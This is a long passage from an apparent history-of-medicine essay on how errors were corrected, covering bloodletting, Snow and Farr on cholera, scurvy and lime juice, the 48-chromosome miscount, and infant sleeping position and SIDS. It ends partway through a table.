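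Evidence from Sweden makes it even harder to believe that bloodletting was abandoned simply because it was refuted. Drakman searched the indexes of the country's two main medical journals and the papers of its medical society, and found no discussion of whether bleeding worked. Doctors stopped reporting that they did it, and from the late 1860s they increasingly described it as a habit of peasants and quacks. In 1860 a Dr Malmberg of Ramsberg, who had prescribed bleeding himself two years earlier, was pleased to report that he had been sternly lecturing people who practised this "despicable art".

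Bennett attributed the decline in bloodletting to better pathology. Carter, in *Edinburgh bloodletting controversy*, notes that Alison thought pathology played some part but could not explain the whole decline. The timing supports Alison on this point, because Edinburgh doctors changed their practice two decades before Bennett's lecture, and doctors generally did so well before anyone had linked particular diseases to particular bacteria. But Alison's own explanation covers only the epidemic fevers. Nobody produced independent evidence that pneumonia had changed, though a doctor could have tested the idea by bleeding half of his patients in the same year, chosen by lot.

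A third explanation at the time was fashion. Fraser dismissed this because he thought medical fashions replace one drug with a similar one, whereas this change reversed the whole principle of treatment. Yet his own history describes repeated reversals. Some Greek physicians rejected bleeding and Galen promoted it, and in the sixteenth century one writer wanted to take two or three pounds of blood at a time while others condemned the practice. These reversals can fairly be called fashion, but that doesn't explain why the last one was permanent.

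Drakman proposes that bloodletting declined because doctors came to imagine the body differently. Early in the century they saw it as open to its surroundings and healthy when its fluids flowed freely. Later they saw it as closed, with limits that needed protecting, so bleeding seemed a dangerous loss. This fits the Swedish reports, which describe bleeding as weakening far more often after about 1860. Drakman shows that competition from homoeopaths cannot be the main cause, because bleeding disappeared just as quickly in Sweden, where homoeopaths had little influence. The reports don't show why the view of the body changed, and doctors may have adopted the new view partly because they had already seen what blood loss did to their patients.

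The best-supported account of the change in Edinburgh begins with patients who fainted in 1831 after losing two or three ounces of blood. Doctors stopped bleeding them, which gave physicians the unbled patients they had previously lacked for comparison. Comparisons such as Dietl's and Bennett's came later. They were flawed, but they gave younger doctors grounds to say that the old practice had always been wrong, which older doctors had not admitted despite seeing patients faint.

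Medical books changed after practice did. Warner reports that contemporaries noticed leading physicians recommending bleeding in print long after they had stopped using it, so a student who knew them only from their writings would have kept learning the treatment. In 1892 William Osler's *Principles and Practice of Medicine*, a standard textbook, still advised moderate bleeding for pneumonia, and later editions kept the advice until 1947 for patients whose hearts were failing.

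## Cholera outbreaks as tests of miasma theory

Cholera let investigators test miasma theory by counting deaths district by district. The disease causes severe vomiting and diarrhoea, and half of those it killed in England died within a day of showing its characteristic symptoms. Epidemics struck the country in 1832, 1848–49, 1853–54 and 1866. By the late 1840s registrars were recording the place and cause of nearly every death, and they counted 53,293 deaths from cholera in 1849. At first these figures strongly supported doctors who blamed bad air.

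### Farr's law of elevation

William Farr ran the statistical department of the General Register Office, which collected the registrars' returns. He checked the deaths of 1848–49 against age, sex, temperature, rainfall, wind, crowding and property values. According to Eyler (2001), in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, the discovery Farr prized most was that deaths in London fell as the ground rose. If *C* is the number of deaths per 10,000 people at a height of *e* feet above the Thames at high water, and *C*′ is the number at another height *e*′, then

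*C* = *C*′ × (*e*′ + 12.8) / (*e* + 12.8)

At 90 feet, for example, 22 people in 10,000 died. The formula predicts 22 × 102.8 / 22.8, or 99, deaths per 10,000 at 10 feet, and the actual figure was 102.

| Height (feet) | Predicted deaths per 10,000 | Observed deaths per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 177 |
| 10 | 99 | 102 |
| 30 | 53 | 65 |
| 50 | 34 | 34 |
| 70 | 27 | 27 |
| 90 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 |
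| 350 | 6 | 7 |

Farr thought the added constant made sense because people in houses live, on average, about 13 feet above the ground. William Duncan, the medical officer of health for Liverpool, then grouped his city's districts by elevation and reported that they followed the same law.

Miasma theory also explained the pattern. Farr's 1852 report, abridged in the General Register Office's *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation*, described the low ground by the river as a basin of rotting matter. In his account, vapour carried the products of decay upward and thinned out like smoke as it rose. The air would therefore be most poisonous beside the Thames and improve quickly over the first few feet of ascent, and the death rate fell in the same way.

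But the formula described averages, and districts at the same height could differ widely. In the nine lowest-lying districts, between 68 and 205 people in 10,000 died. Westminster had the lowest rate of the nine and was the only one supplied by the Chelsea Company, which filtered its water carefully. The other eight relied on the companies that served south London. Farr had also grouped the districts by water supply. Deaths were 15 in 10,000 where the water came from the Thames at Kew and Hammersmith, upstream of most of the sewage, and 123 in 10,000 where it came from the river between Battersea and Waterloo Bridge.

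The poorest and lowest districts generally had the worst water, as Farr knew, so height and water supply were confounded. He treated dirty water as another source of vapour, and supported this with the Royal Observatory's estimates of evaporation from the Thames. Duncan's result in Liverpool could not show whether height itself mattered, because repeating the calculation in another city does not separate height from whatever else changes with it. Snow, a London doctor who specialised in anaesthesia, had already argued in 1849 that height affected cholera in London only through the drinking water.

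In *John Snow, William Farr and the 1849 outbreak of cholera*, Bingham, Verlander and Cheal (2004) reanalysed Farr's cholera figures for 38 districts, estimating the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The height of the ground, the water supply and the poor rate, a local tax for poor relief, each had a separate effect, and they argue that water most deserved further investigation. Height could matter even without poisonous vapour, because low ground drains badly and sewage seeps into its wells.

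### Two water companies in the same streets

John Snow had reached his theory by thinking about symptoms. Most epidemic diseases begin with fever, but cholera begins in the gut. He inferred that patients swallow the poison, which multiplies in their intestines, leaves the body in their evacuations, and reaches other people on unwashed hands or in drinking water. Farr called this in many respects the most important theory of cholera so far, but did not accept it.

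In November 1853 Farr described a comparison that would settle the question, between two groups of people who lived at the same elevation, with equal space and equal means, one drinking water from Battersea and the other from Kew. He did not think London offered such a comparison, according to *Historiographical Unpacking*, a historian's reconstruction of the inquiry, but Snow realised that it did.

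The Southwark and Vauxhall Company and the Lambeth Company piped water to the districts south of the Thames. Because they had once competed for customers house by house, both had pipes in many of the same streets, and next-door neighbours often had different suppliers. In 1849 both companies took their water from the Thames in London, among the sewer outlets, and cholera was about as severe in the districts they shared as in those with Southwark and Vauxhall water alone. In 1852 the Lambeth Company moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of the tide and the city's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company kept its intake at Battersea.

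Cholera returned in 1853. Snow found 114 deaths per 100,000 people in areas where only the Southwark and Vauxhall Company supplied water, 60 in areas where it and the Lambeth Company both did, and none among the 14,632 people in areas where only Lambeth did. But the areas could differ in many ways besides their water, so he decided to compare houses.

In *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855), John Snow described the streets supplied by two water companies as an experiment that circumstances had "placed ready made before the observer". About 300,000 people lived in the districts that both companies supplied. They included rich and poor, in large and small houses, and most did not know that their water differed from their neighbours'. Snow only had to find out which company supplied each house where someone died.

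When the epidemic resumed in July 1854, Snow obtained the addresses of the dead from the General Register Office and went from door to door to find out who supplied their water. He began in Kennington, where 44 people had died. The Southwark and Vauxhall company supplied 38 of the houses, the Lambeth company supplied four, and two had wells. Many tenants could not name their company because the landlord paid the bill, so Snow took samples of their water home and tested them for salt with silver nitrate. Southwark and Vauxhall drew its water at Battersea, where the tide brought in sea water. Its water contained about 38 grains of salt per gallon, compared with less than one grain in Lambeth's. A medical colleague, John Joseph Whiting, covered most of the districts that Lambeth did not reach.

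*Snow's "Grand Experiment"*, a teaching page on the study, gives the results for the first seven weeks of the epidemic.

| Company | Houses | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 37 |

If people in Lambeth houses had died at the Southwark and Vauxhall rate, about 820 of them would have died instead of 98. A reader can understand these figures without knowing about germs, so they are a fair test for any person or machine that has learned only miasma theory. The gap was widest in the first four weeks, when the Southwark and Vauxhall rate was about 14 times the Lambeth rate. In the last ten weeks it was about five times the Lambeth rate. The gap would narrow in this way if the first patients caught cholera from the water and then passed it directly to people around them.

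### What could still have confounded the comparison

The table covers more than the experiment in the shared streets. Snow did not yet know how many houses each company supplied in each sub-district, so he had to divide the deaths by the total number of houses each company supplied. *Historiographical Unpacking* reports that only 62% of the people in the two companies' territory lived in districts that both supplied. Of the 1,263 deaths in Southwark and Vauxhall houses, 756 came from the sub-districts Whiting had covered, where Lambeth had few customers or none. Whiting left London after checking four of the seven weeks, and Snow filled in the other three by assuming that the company's share of the deaths had stayed the same.

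Edmund Parkes, a respected authority on cholera, noticed the first problem when he reviewed the book. The companies' whole territories differed in elevation, income and housing, and he thought any of these might affect cholera rates.

Snow obtained most of the missing numbers two years later. *Cholera and the Water Supply* (1856) gives results for the sub-districts he had visited himself, which included nearly all the shared streets. Over seven weeks, 47 in 10,000 people with Southwark and Vauxhall water died, compared with 7 in 10,000 with Lambeth water. Both rates are slightly too high, because the official list of houses left out streets without a death. Southwark and Vauxhall customers died at a higher rate in every sub-district that both companies supplied. In Whiting's sub-districts, their rate was 59 in 10,000, so neighbourhood may have made some difference, but a much smaller one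 than water.

Some individual places also had death rates that a believer in miasma would not expect. Lambeth Church, first part, was a crowded, dirty sub-district by the river that had mostly Lambeth water, and 27 people in 10,000 died of cholera there during the whole epidemic. Clapham was thinly populated and fairly genteel, but most of its piped water came from Southwark and Vauxhall, and 103 people in 10,000 died there.

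The change over time is even harder to attribute to elevation or housing. In 1849 the parish of Christchurch had a slightly higher death rate than St Saviour's next door. By 1853 most of Christchurch had the new Lambeth water, while St Saviour's had none. That year cholera killed 43 people per 100,000 in Christchurch and 227 in St Saviour's. The parishes' elevation had not changed, so Farr's law could not account for the difference.

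Some doubts remain about Snow's comparison. Owners and occupiers had originally chosen between the companies, and Snow said the two groups of customers were alike without measuring whether they were. He also classified each house knowing which answer he expected. Eyler adds that the salt content of the water at Battersea varied up to twentyfold over time and that Snow learned this only afterwards, although he had checked many of his tests against receipts.

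John Simon, a leading public health official, made a separate count and found a smaller gap between the two companies. By his figures, 125 in 10,000 Southwark and Vauxhall customers died, against 37 in 10,000 Lambeth customers. Snow's figures for the whole 1854 epidemic were 160 and 27. Snow replied that Simon's staff had matched lists of addresses in streets where many houses had no number or had recently been renumbered. Since far more deaths occurred in Southwark and Vauxhall houses, most mistakes would wrongly assign one of those deaths to Lambeth and make the two companies look more alike. Snow's reasoning is sound, and even by Simon's figures, the death rate among Southwark and Vauxhall customers was more than three times the rate among Lambeth customers.

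### The Broad Street pump

The outbreak around Broad Street in Soho is much more famous than the South London study, but it is weaker evidence. *Map-making and myth-making in Broad Street* (Brody, Rip and colleagues, 2000) shows that most of the popular story is wrong. In that story, Snow mapped the deaths, saw that they clustered around a pump, took off its handle and ended the epidemic. Snow actually suspected the water from the start because of his theory, and he first exhibited a map in December 1854, three months after the outbreak. An engineer, Edmund Cooper, had already mapped the deaths in September to find out whether the sewers were responsible, and had noticed nothing special about the pump. Parish officials had the handle removed on 8 September, after Snow presented his findings to them the previous evening.

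By then the outbreak was nearly over, as Snow's own count of new fatal attacks shows.

| Date | Fatal attacks |
|---|---|
| 31 August | 56 |
| 1 September | 143 |
| 2 September | 116 |
| 3 September | 54 |
| 4 September | 46 |
| 5 September | 36 |
| 6 September | 20 |
| 7 September | 28 |
| 8 September (handle removed) | 12 |
| 9 September | 11 |
| 10 September | 5 |

Many residents had fled. Snow wrote that it was "impossible to decide" whether the well was still poisonous when the handle came off.

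John Snow investigated 83 deaths, 73 of them in homes nearer to the Broad Street pump than to any other. Relatives told him that 61 of the 73 people had drunk its water and six had not, and he could learn nothing about the other six. But he did not know how many of the survivors had drunk it too. The pump was unusually popular, and if nearly everyone nearby used it, most of those who died would have drunk its water even if something else had killed them.

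Snow had better evidence from people who drank different water from their neighbours. A brewery near the pump employed more than seventy men, who drank malt liquor and had a separate well, and none of them died. At a workhouse with its own well, five of the 535 inmates died, when more than a hundred would have died at the rate of the surrounding streets. A widow in Hampstead, who had not been near Broad Street for months, liked the pump's water and had a bottle sent out by cart. She and a visiting niece drank it and died, though there was no cholera where either of them lived.

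Snow also suggested that the six who had reportedly not drunk from the pump might have drunk its water without knowing it. Pubs mixed it with spirits, coffee-shops served it at dinner, and small shops sold it with effervescing powder as sherbet. This was plausible, but a believer in miasma could explain away cases that didn't fit in much the same way.

Parkes thought Snow's map suggested that bad air was the cause, because the deaths thinned out in a rough circle, as they would around a source of vapour. He added that London had so many pumps that any outbreak would have had one near its centre. On a later version of the map, Snow marked the area where the Broad Street pump was the nearest on foot. Its outline was irregular, and deaths became rare or stopped where another pump was clearly nearer.

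In the spring of 1855 a local clergyman, Henry Whitehead, found the probable source of the outbreak. A baby at 40 Broad Street had fallen ill with diarrhoea at the end of August 1854, and her mother had emptied the water from washing her nappies into the house drain. Workmen dug beside the well and found decayed brickwork in both the drain and the well, which were a few feet apart.

### The Board of Health's inquiry

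The government investigated the 1854 epidemic on a much larger scale. Its General Board of Health appointed a scientific committee of five eminent physicians, including Farr and Simon. *A Rivalry of Foulness* (Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, 1998) describes the results, which filled four reports and a 352-page appendix with 98 tables. The investigators recorded temperature, rainfall, air pressure, humidity, wind, ozone and cloud, and compared them with daily deaths. Inspectors went through 800 houses around Broad Street and listed every open cesspool, foul drain and filthy privy.

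The chemist Richard Dundas Thomson drew air from hospital wards through distilled water and examined the water under a microscope. He saw tiny moving organisms, which he called vibriones, only in the sample from a ward full of cholera patients. Arthur Hassall, a microscopist, found them in every sample of cholera patients' watery stools, but very few in healthy stools. He was probably looking at the cause of the disease, but concluded that the organisms merely flourished in the conditions cholera created. Both men ranked the water companies by the purity of their water, putting Lambeth first and Southwark and Vauxhall at or near the bottom.

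The committee nevertheless decided that the distribution of cholera in London depended more on air than on water. It believed that still air, high pressure and a river that stayed warm at night had filled the low districts with impure vapour, and that a ferment in the atmosphere then turned impurities in the air or water into poison. The committee rejected Snow's account of Broad Street because it saw no proof that sewage had reached the well or that people who drank from it had suffered more than others. These objections were fair at the time, since Whitehead had not yet made his discovery.

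The committee's own theory was much harder to test than Snow's. The committee wrote that its hypothesis "would include and explain" the facts, and since it allowed either air or water to carry the poison, it is hard to think of a fact it could not have explained. Paneth and colleagues note that the inspectors recorded cholera in filthy houses but paid little attention to clean households that fell ill or filthy ones that escaped. The inspectors saw no significance in the healthy brewery workers, but if those men had been drinking from the pump, their health would have been strong evidence against Snow's theory.

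### Why doctors preferred Farr's work

In April 1852 The Spectator called Farr's report one of his ablest. Eyler finds that doctors in the 1850s regarded it as authoritative and thought Snow's work ingenious but flawed. Farr had weighed many possible causes and produced a law that came within three deaths per 10,000 of the observed average at seven of his eight heights. He explained the law with a theory that most of his readers already held. Snow had not studied epidemics before, and he wanted to replace a long list of causes with one.

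Snow's critics also had evidence. Parkes recalled that during the 1832 epidemic people had tasted and even drunk the evacuations of cholera patients without harm, and that the washerwomen who cleaned patients' clothes were not especially affected. William Baly, a member of the Board's committee, had asked why two districts with the same Chelsea Company water had such different death rates in 1849, 28 per 10,000 in Belgrave and 68 in Westminster. Snow answered that cholera also spread from person to person in Westminster's crowded homes. This was reasonable, but it meant that he too could cite a second cause when water did not explain the deaths.

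Historians still disagree about how well Snow handled evidence against his theory. Eyler thinks Snow ignored facts that did not suit him and that Farr was the more open-minded of the two. Paneth and colleagues had argued three years earlier that Snow looked for cases that could have proved him wrong. His work on Broad Street gives some support to both views, since his visit to the brewery fits Paneth's and his suggestion about sherbet fits Eyler's. The South London study is less open to Eyler's criticism, because Snow could not have known in advance what he would find at each house, and a few hundred more deaths in houses supplied by the Lambeth company would have ruined his case.

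Snow's comparison of the two water companies persuaded people only in part. The Board's committee accepted that sewage in water contributed to cholera. Farr agreed, but still believed that most of the poison entered through the lungs, perhaps as vapour from cisterns and taps. Snow's figures could not exclude this, because they showed that one company's customers died of cholera at a higher rate, but not how the water harmed them. In 1856 Simon published his own study of the two companies. He described the situation as an experiment, in language very like Snow's, but did not mention him.

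### East London in 1866

Farr changed his mind during the next epidemic, in 1866. By then Snow was dead, and most of London's medical officers were still sceptical of his theory. Early in the outbreak, Farr's returns showed excess deaths among people who got their water from the East London Waterworks Company. He published the figures and pressed for an investigation. Inspectors found that the company had been illegally pumping water from a reservoir at Old Ford that it claimed it no longer used, and that sewage from West Ham had got into the reservoir.

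Only the East London company's area had extremely high death rates, and the highest were among people supplied with water from Old Ford. Deaths there also fell unusually suddenly, which Farr attributed to changes the company made once the public knew about the deaths. He concluded that water had determined the character of the whole epidemic. He thought personal contact, air and sewer vapour together had caused no more than five deaths per 10,000 people.

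Eyler thinks the figures alone do not explain this conversion. In the 1840s Farr thought the poison was a lifeless chemical ferment, which could easily float in vapour. By 1866 he was reading the French chemist Louis Pasteur on fermentation and thought of the poison as tiny particles that behaved much like living things. Having a suitable cause made Snow's theory easier to believe. Even so, Farr never gave up his elevation law. Snow had called the original version a "remarkable coincidence", but Farr published modified versions for both later epidemics.

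### Koch, Pettenkofer and Hamburg

In 1854, the year Hassall dismissed the organisms he saw, the Italian microscopist Filippo Pacini examined cholera patients in Florence and concluded that the same organisms caused the disease. Few doctors took notice. In 1883 and 1884 the German bacteriologist Robert Koch found a comma-shaped bacillus in the intestines of cholera victims in Egypt and India, and grew it in pure culture. He also found it in a pond in Calcutta that local people used for washing and drinking. But he could not use it to give animals cholera, so critics could still argue that the bacillus accompanied the disease without causing it.

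Max von Pettenkofer, professor of hygiene in Munich, was the most eminent of these critics. He accepted that cholera involved a germ, but believed it had to mature in damp, porous soil before it could start an epidemic. If he was right, a fresh culture would be almost harmless. In October 1892, at the age of 73, he neutralised his stomach acid and drank a fresh culture. He had diarrhoea for several days and recovered. His pupil Rudolf Emmerich did the same, became more seriously ill and also recovered. Pettenkofer maintained that neither of them had contracted cholera, while Koch's supporters could say that both had mild cases.

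Pettenkofer ran an experiment rather than just observing, but two people were far too few for a reliable test. Many Soho residents had drunk from the Broad Street pump without falling ill. If one in ten people who swallow the bacillus becomes dangerously ill, two volunteers have about an 81% chance of both avoiding dangerous illness. The people who drank evacuations from cholera patients in 1832 may also have been lucky.

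A far larger comparison was possible in Hamburg that same year. Cholera killed about 8,600 people there, roughly 13 in every thousand, compared with about two in every thousand in the adjoining town of Altona. The border ran between city streets, and people on both sides had the same weather, air and soil. Both towns drank from the Elbe. Altona drew its water downstream of Hamburg's sewers but filtered it slowly through beds of sand, while Hamburg did not filter its water at all. Koch pointed out that a group of houses on the Hamburg side of the border had Altona's water and escaped the disease.

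Pettenkofer's theory did not explain why cholera would stop at a town boundary. He held on to it, but Hamburg opened its own water filters in 1893 and most doctors sided with Koch. Some of them rejected the idea that bad air causes disease so firmly that they later neglected infections that do spread through the air.

### Good results from a false theory

By this time London had largely rid itself of cholera, partly by acting on miasma theory. In the hot summer of 1858 the stench of the Thames became unbearable in the Houses of Parliament, and the government soon gave the engineer Joseph Bazalgette the money for a system of sewers that carried the city's waste to outfalls well to the east. The sewers were meant mainly to remove the smell, but they also kept sewage away from where Londoners got their water. After 1866 London had no more cholera epidemics. The sewers were only part of the reason,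 because an Act of 1852 had also ordered the water companies to move their Thames intakes above the tidal stretch of the river.

Earlier attempts to remove filth had made the water more dangerous. Londoners replaced the cesspools under their houses with water closets, which flushed the waste into the river. Snow judged that the Thames was dirtier at Battersea in 1849 than it had been at London Bridge in 1832, mainly because of this change. Hull replaced its scanty supply of spring water with a plentiful one, as sanitary reformers recommended, but drew it from a tidal river that carried the town's sewage. Cholera killed about 300 people there in 1832 and 1,178 in 1849. Exeter moved its water intake two miles upstream of the town, and its cholera deaths fell from 347 to 44. Hamburg had been building modern sewers since the 1840s, but they could not protect people who drank unfiltered river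 water.

Clearing away filth removed both smells and germs, so any resulting improvement in health fitted either theory. To tell the theories apart, somebody had to find places where foul air and infected water did not occur together, and London had some. People thought the Broad Street water was pure, and it contained less visible impurity than water from other pumps that did no harm. Saffron Hill smelled much worse than Soho but had very little cholera. Cooper reported that the six men he had sent into Soho's sewers after the outbreak were all healthy.

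Officials who were already cleaning up the city had little reason to look for such cases. John Sutherland, the Board of Health's chief inspector, thought the dispute over how dirty water caused harm was "really of no great practical value", since everyone agreed that the water was dangerous. But the choice of theory affected what officials did. During the Broad Street outbreak they spent heavily on spreading lime in the streets to counteract vapours. They made no arrangements to isolate patients, because they did not believe that patients could infect other people. Arthur Newsholme, a later public health official who had known Simon and Chadwick, admired their campaign against filth and credited it with bringing cleaner water. He also thought that their disbelief in contagion had delayed the measure that would have reduced disease fastest, a perfectly safe water supply.

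## Four later cases in which correction was lost, delayed or overdone

Once most doctors had given up bloodletting and miasma theory, neither came back. Other corrections went less smoothly. The British navy prevented scurvy for decades, and then its doctors lost confidence in the remedy. Biologists miscounted human chromosomes for more than thirty years, even though they could see them. Baby-care books recommended a dangerous sleeping position long after the first studies found evidence against it. The rejection of miasma theory went too far, which helped keep a wrong figure for the size of airborne particles in official guidance for decades.

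### Scurvy and the weaker fruit

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, which people have to get from food. The gums swell, the limbs darken, and without the vitamin the patient eventually dies. Sailors discovered the cure more than once. Vasco da Gama's crew fell ill off East Africa, and on 6 April 1498 they bought oranges from Moorish traders. The record of the voyage reports six days later that all the sick had recovered, according to the dental review *Vitamin C and Its Role in Periodontal Diseases*. In 1735 the army doctor Johann Kramer advised ships to carry sauerkraut, or to hurry to Portugal and treat their sick with orange juice.

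James Lind, surgeon of HMS *Salisbury*, compared remedies for scurvy in 1747. According to the medical history *Scurvy*, he divided twelve sailors with the disease into six pairs and added a different remedy to each pair's diet. One pair ate two oranges and a lemon a day, while others took remedies such as cider, vinegar, sea water and dilute sulphuric acid. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the two men was fit for duty and the other was well enough to nurse the rest. If the remedies had made no difference, there was a 1 in 66 chance that the two best recoveries would both be in the fruit pair. The chance that both would be in the same pair, whichever it was, was 1 in 11, so a reader with no prior reason to favour fruit could reasonably have asked for a second trial.

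Lind blamed scurvy on damp air, which he thought blocked sailors' perspiration, rather than on a lack of fruit. To preserve citrus juice, he recommended heating it down to a syrup, which destroys much of the vitamin C. Other surgeons had better results with stored juice. Gillespie, in *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer*, described a Dutch ship that the British captured in 1782 with more than 1,200 gallons of lime juice aboard. His hospital in St Lucia used some of it, and he judged it almost as good as fresh juice and wanted the navy to carry it.

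In 1795 the Admiralty began to issue lemon juice to the fleet. Fifty years later a reviewer of *Observations on Scurvy, Especially with Reference to Its Pathological Anatomy* wrote that scurvy had practically ceased in the navy since "1795 or 96" but was still frequent on merchant ships. Merchant ships differed from warships in other ways, but the timing and size of the change made lemon juice a very good candidate to explain the navy's decline in scurvy.

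The navy knew that the juice worked but not which ingredient was responsible. Most doctors credited the acid, and people used the words "lemon" and "lime" loosely. In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with more acidic limes from the British West Indies. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute in London tested both fruits on animals. They found that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as effective as lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice gave almost no protection.

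Hardly anyone noticed the change at first, because steamships had shortened voyages and crews ate fresh food in port before scurvy had time to develop. Polar crews could not restock in port. Scurvy struck the sledging parties of the British Arctic expedition of 1875–76, and an official inquiry blamed the commander for sending them out without lime juice. *Addenda to the Report of a Case of Scurvy* describes another polar crew, in which 6 of 28 people fell ill. The two sickest both took lime juice, but only one improved quickly, while the other stayed the same until spring. The doctor suggested that the second man had been too anxious about his wife and children for the juice to work.

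Doctors had many other explanations for scurvy. HMS *Investigator* spent two years and nine months in the Arctic in the 1850s before the disease appeared, and the notice *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy* (1859) attributed the delay to hygiene, including dry decks, flannel next to the skin, daily sea-bathing and cheerfulness. The journal note *Items* (1868) reported that a St Petersburg researcher named Prussak had produced scurvy-like blotches in frogs by injecting them with salt water, which seemed to support an older theory that salt meat caused scurvy. Prussak also used dogs, but both animals make their own vitamin C, so no diet would have given them the disease.

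By the 1890s bacteriology had led to a newer theory, that scurvy came from poisons that bacteria produce in badly preserved meat. The evidence for it was respectable. On Frederick Jackson's expedition to Franz Josef Land, from 1894 to 1897, the men on shore ate fresh bear meat and stayed well, while sailors on the ship lived on preserved food, took lime juice and got scurvy. But fresh meat contains a little vitamin C if it isn't overcooked, and tinned meat has next to none. The two diets differed in vitamin C as well as in bacteria, so the comparison could not show which one mattered, and the failure of the lime juice made citrus look useless. In May 1900 *The Lime-Juice Ration* called the belief in vegetables and lime juice "an article of medical faith".

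*Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* describes scurvy as one of the main health worries of Robert Falcon Scott's Antarctic expedition of 1901–04. Scott's senior doctor, Reginald Koettlitz, had been with Jackson and believed the tainted-food theory, so the expedition inspected each tin before using it. Scurvy broke out anyway in 1902 and went away when the men ate fresh seal meat, which again fitted the theory. In 1911, on Scott's last expedition, the surgeon Edward Atkinson was still teaching that bacteria caused scurvy by poisoning the blood. About six months later Edward Evans, Scott's second-in-command, nearly died of scurvy on his way back towards the coast.

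By then, two Norwegians, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, had published the experiment that settled the matter. They were studying beriberi, another disease of ships' crews, and in 1907 they reported that guinea pigs fed grain and bread had developed scurvy instead. Fresh cabbage or lemon juice protected the animals. Guinea pigs, like people, cannot make vitamin C, so researchers could now give similar animals diets that differed in a single food and see the result within weeks.

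Nobody has a good count of the harm done by losing the remedy. Few crews were away long enough to get scurvy, though it also appeared in babies who were not fed breast milk. Real experience misled these doctors, because the juice they were testing had stopped working. They had inherited the word "lime-juice" and a theory about acid, which together hid the change of fruit.

### Forty-eight chromosomes

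Chromosomes are the threads that carry a cell's genes, and a biologist can count them under a microscope when the cell divides. Estimates for humans at the end of the nineteenth century ranged from 16 to 38, according to *History and evolution of cytogenetics*. In 1912 Hans de Winiwarter reported 47 in men and 48 in women. The American zoologist Theophilus Painter then found the small Y chromosome, which de Winiwarter had missed, and in 1921 he settled on 48 for both sexes. Two years later he noted that his best cells showed only 46, but he kept 48. Over the next 33 years, at least 40 studies reported the same number.

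Humans have 46 chromosomes. Biologists counted them in thin slices of tissue, where the chromosomes lay tangled and the blade could cut through them. This explains why people miscounted, but not why they kept getting the same wrong number. In 1952 Tao-Chiuh Hsu, a researcher in Texas, reported 48 chromosomes in 91 of 124 human spleen cells and in all four of the skin cells he counted. He found 46 in only 11 of the spleen cells. If he had been guessing at tangles, his counts should have been spread more evenly around 46. He probably resolved doubtful clumps in favour of the number he had learned, and stopped looking when he reached it.

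*A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* recounts that during the same work Hsu accidentally treated some cells with too weak a salt solution, which separated the chromosomes and made their shapes clearer. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, at Lund in Sweden, combined this technique with two others, according to *The reversal of human phylogeny*. They grew the cells in culture, which gave them whole cells rather than slices, and added colchicine, a drug that stops cells in the middle of dividing and shortens the chromosomes. In 1956 they reported a count of 46 chromosomes.

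Tjio and Levan also mentioned colleagues who had been studying liver cells from human embryos. The group had repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes but had put the study aside because they could not find the other two. They trusted the accepted count of 48 over their own slides and took the correct number for a failure of technique, much as Vesalius's predecessors had explained away a body that did not match Galen.

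The correction was quick once the slides were clear, and Charles Ford and John Hamerton confirmed the count of 46 in England the same year. The mistake harmed no patients directly, but it held back the study of inherited disorders. In 1959 French researchers reported that children with Down syndrome have 47 chromosomes. Someone who believed that the normal number was 48 would have concluded that these children were missing a chromosome, when they have an extra one.

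### Putting babies to sleep on their fronts

Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the sudden death of a baby under a year old that remains unexplained after a full investigation. In 1944 Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noticed that about two-thirds of the babies who had apparently suffocated in bed were lying face down, although most babies then slept in other positions. A short-lived campaign against front sleeping followed. In 1945 a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only when he used a rubber sheet. He rejected the suffocation theory and added that it made parents blame themselves. But his experiment could not show that front sleeping was safe, because it tested only one way in which the position might kill.

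For *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005), Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues collected 83 books and pamphlets on baby care from 1940 to 2002. One from 1943 recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts, as did a substantial share of those from 1954 to 1988. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended the back in its 1955 edition and the front in 1956. Spock argued that a baby on his back was more likely to choke if he vomited, and might flatten one side of his head. Many other authors repeated this. There is some truth in the claim about flattening, but Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence that babies on their backs inhale more vomit.

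An individual doctor was unlikely to notice the harm. Even if two babies in every thousand died of SIDS, a doctor with thirty newborns a year would see one such death in about seventeen years. Detecting the harm required comparing babies who died with similar babies who lived. The first two such studies, by Carpenter in London and Froggatt in Northern Ireland, appeared in 1965 and 1970. Pooled together, they show that the odds of sleeping on the front rather than the back were about three times as high among the babies who died as among those who lived (odds ratio 2.93, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47).

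Gilbert and colleagues conclude that the evidence was available from 1970. That date is a little early. Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026) quotes the 1965 study as saying that the babies who died were "less likely to have been placed supine", meaning on their backs. But Carpenter's figures for each position were not published until 1972, and then only as a chart. He gave Gilbert's team the actual numbers much later. His study also compared the position in which a coroner's officers found the dead babies with the usual position of the living ones. Froggatt doubted his own result because it was no longer statistically significant when he used the position in which the babies were found. And when Gilbert and colleagues compared front sleeping with all other positions combined, the difference did not become significant until 1986.

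The evidence available in the early 1970s justified a larger study, though perhaps not a change in the advice. The delay that followed is harder to excuse, because several researchers were collecting data on sleeping position, yet nobody published a study of it between 1970 and 1986. One investigator, Bergman, found that 85% of SIDS victims in a large American study were on their fronts. Bergman asserted that the proportion was the same for babies in general, but gave no figures for them.

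The advice also hid its own effects. Families at low risk of SIDS were more likely to follow it, which Gilbert and colleagues call the "healthy adopter" effect. Suppose that front sleeping triples every baby's risk, and that half of all families are at low risk and half at high risk. Among babies on their backs, 1 in 1,000 dies in the low-risk families and 4 in 1,000 in the high-risk ones. If 80% of low-risk families and 40% of high-risk families follow whatever the books recommend, an investigator would find these rates:

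| Advice at the time | Deaths per 1,000 on the front | Deaths per 1,000 on the back | Apparent increase in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the front | 6.0 | 3.25 | 1.8 times |
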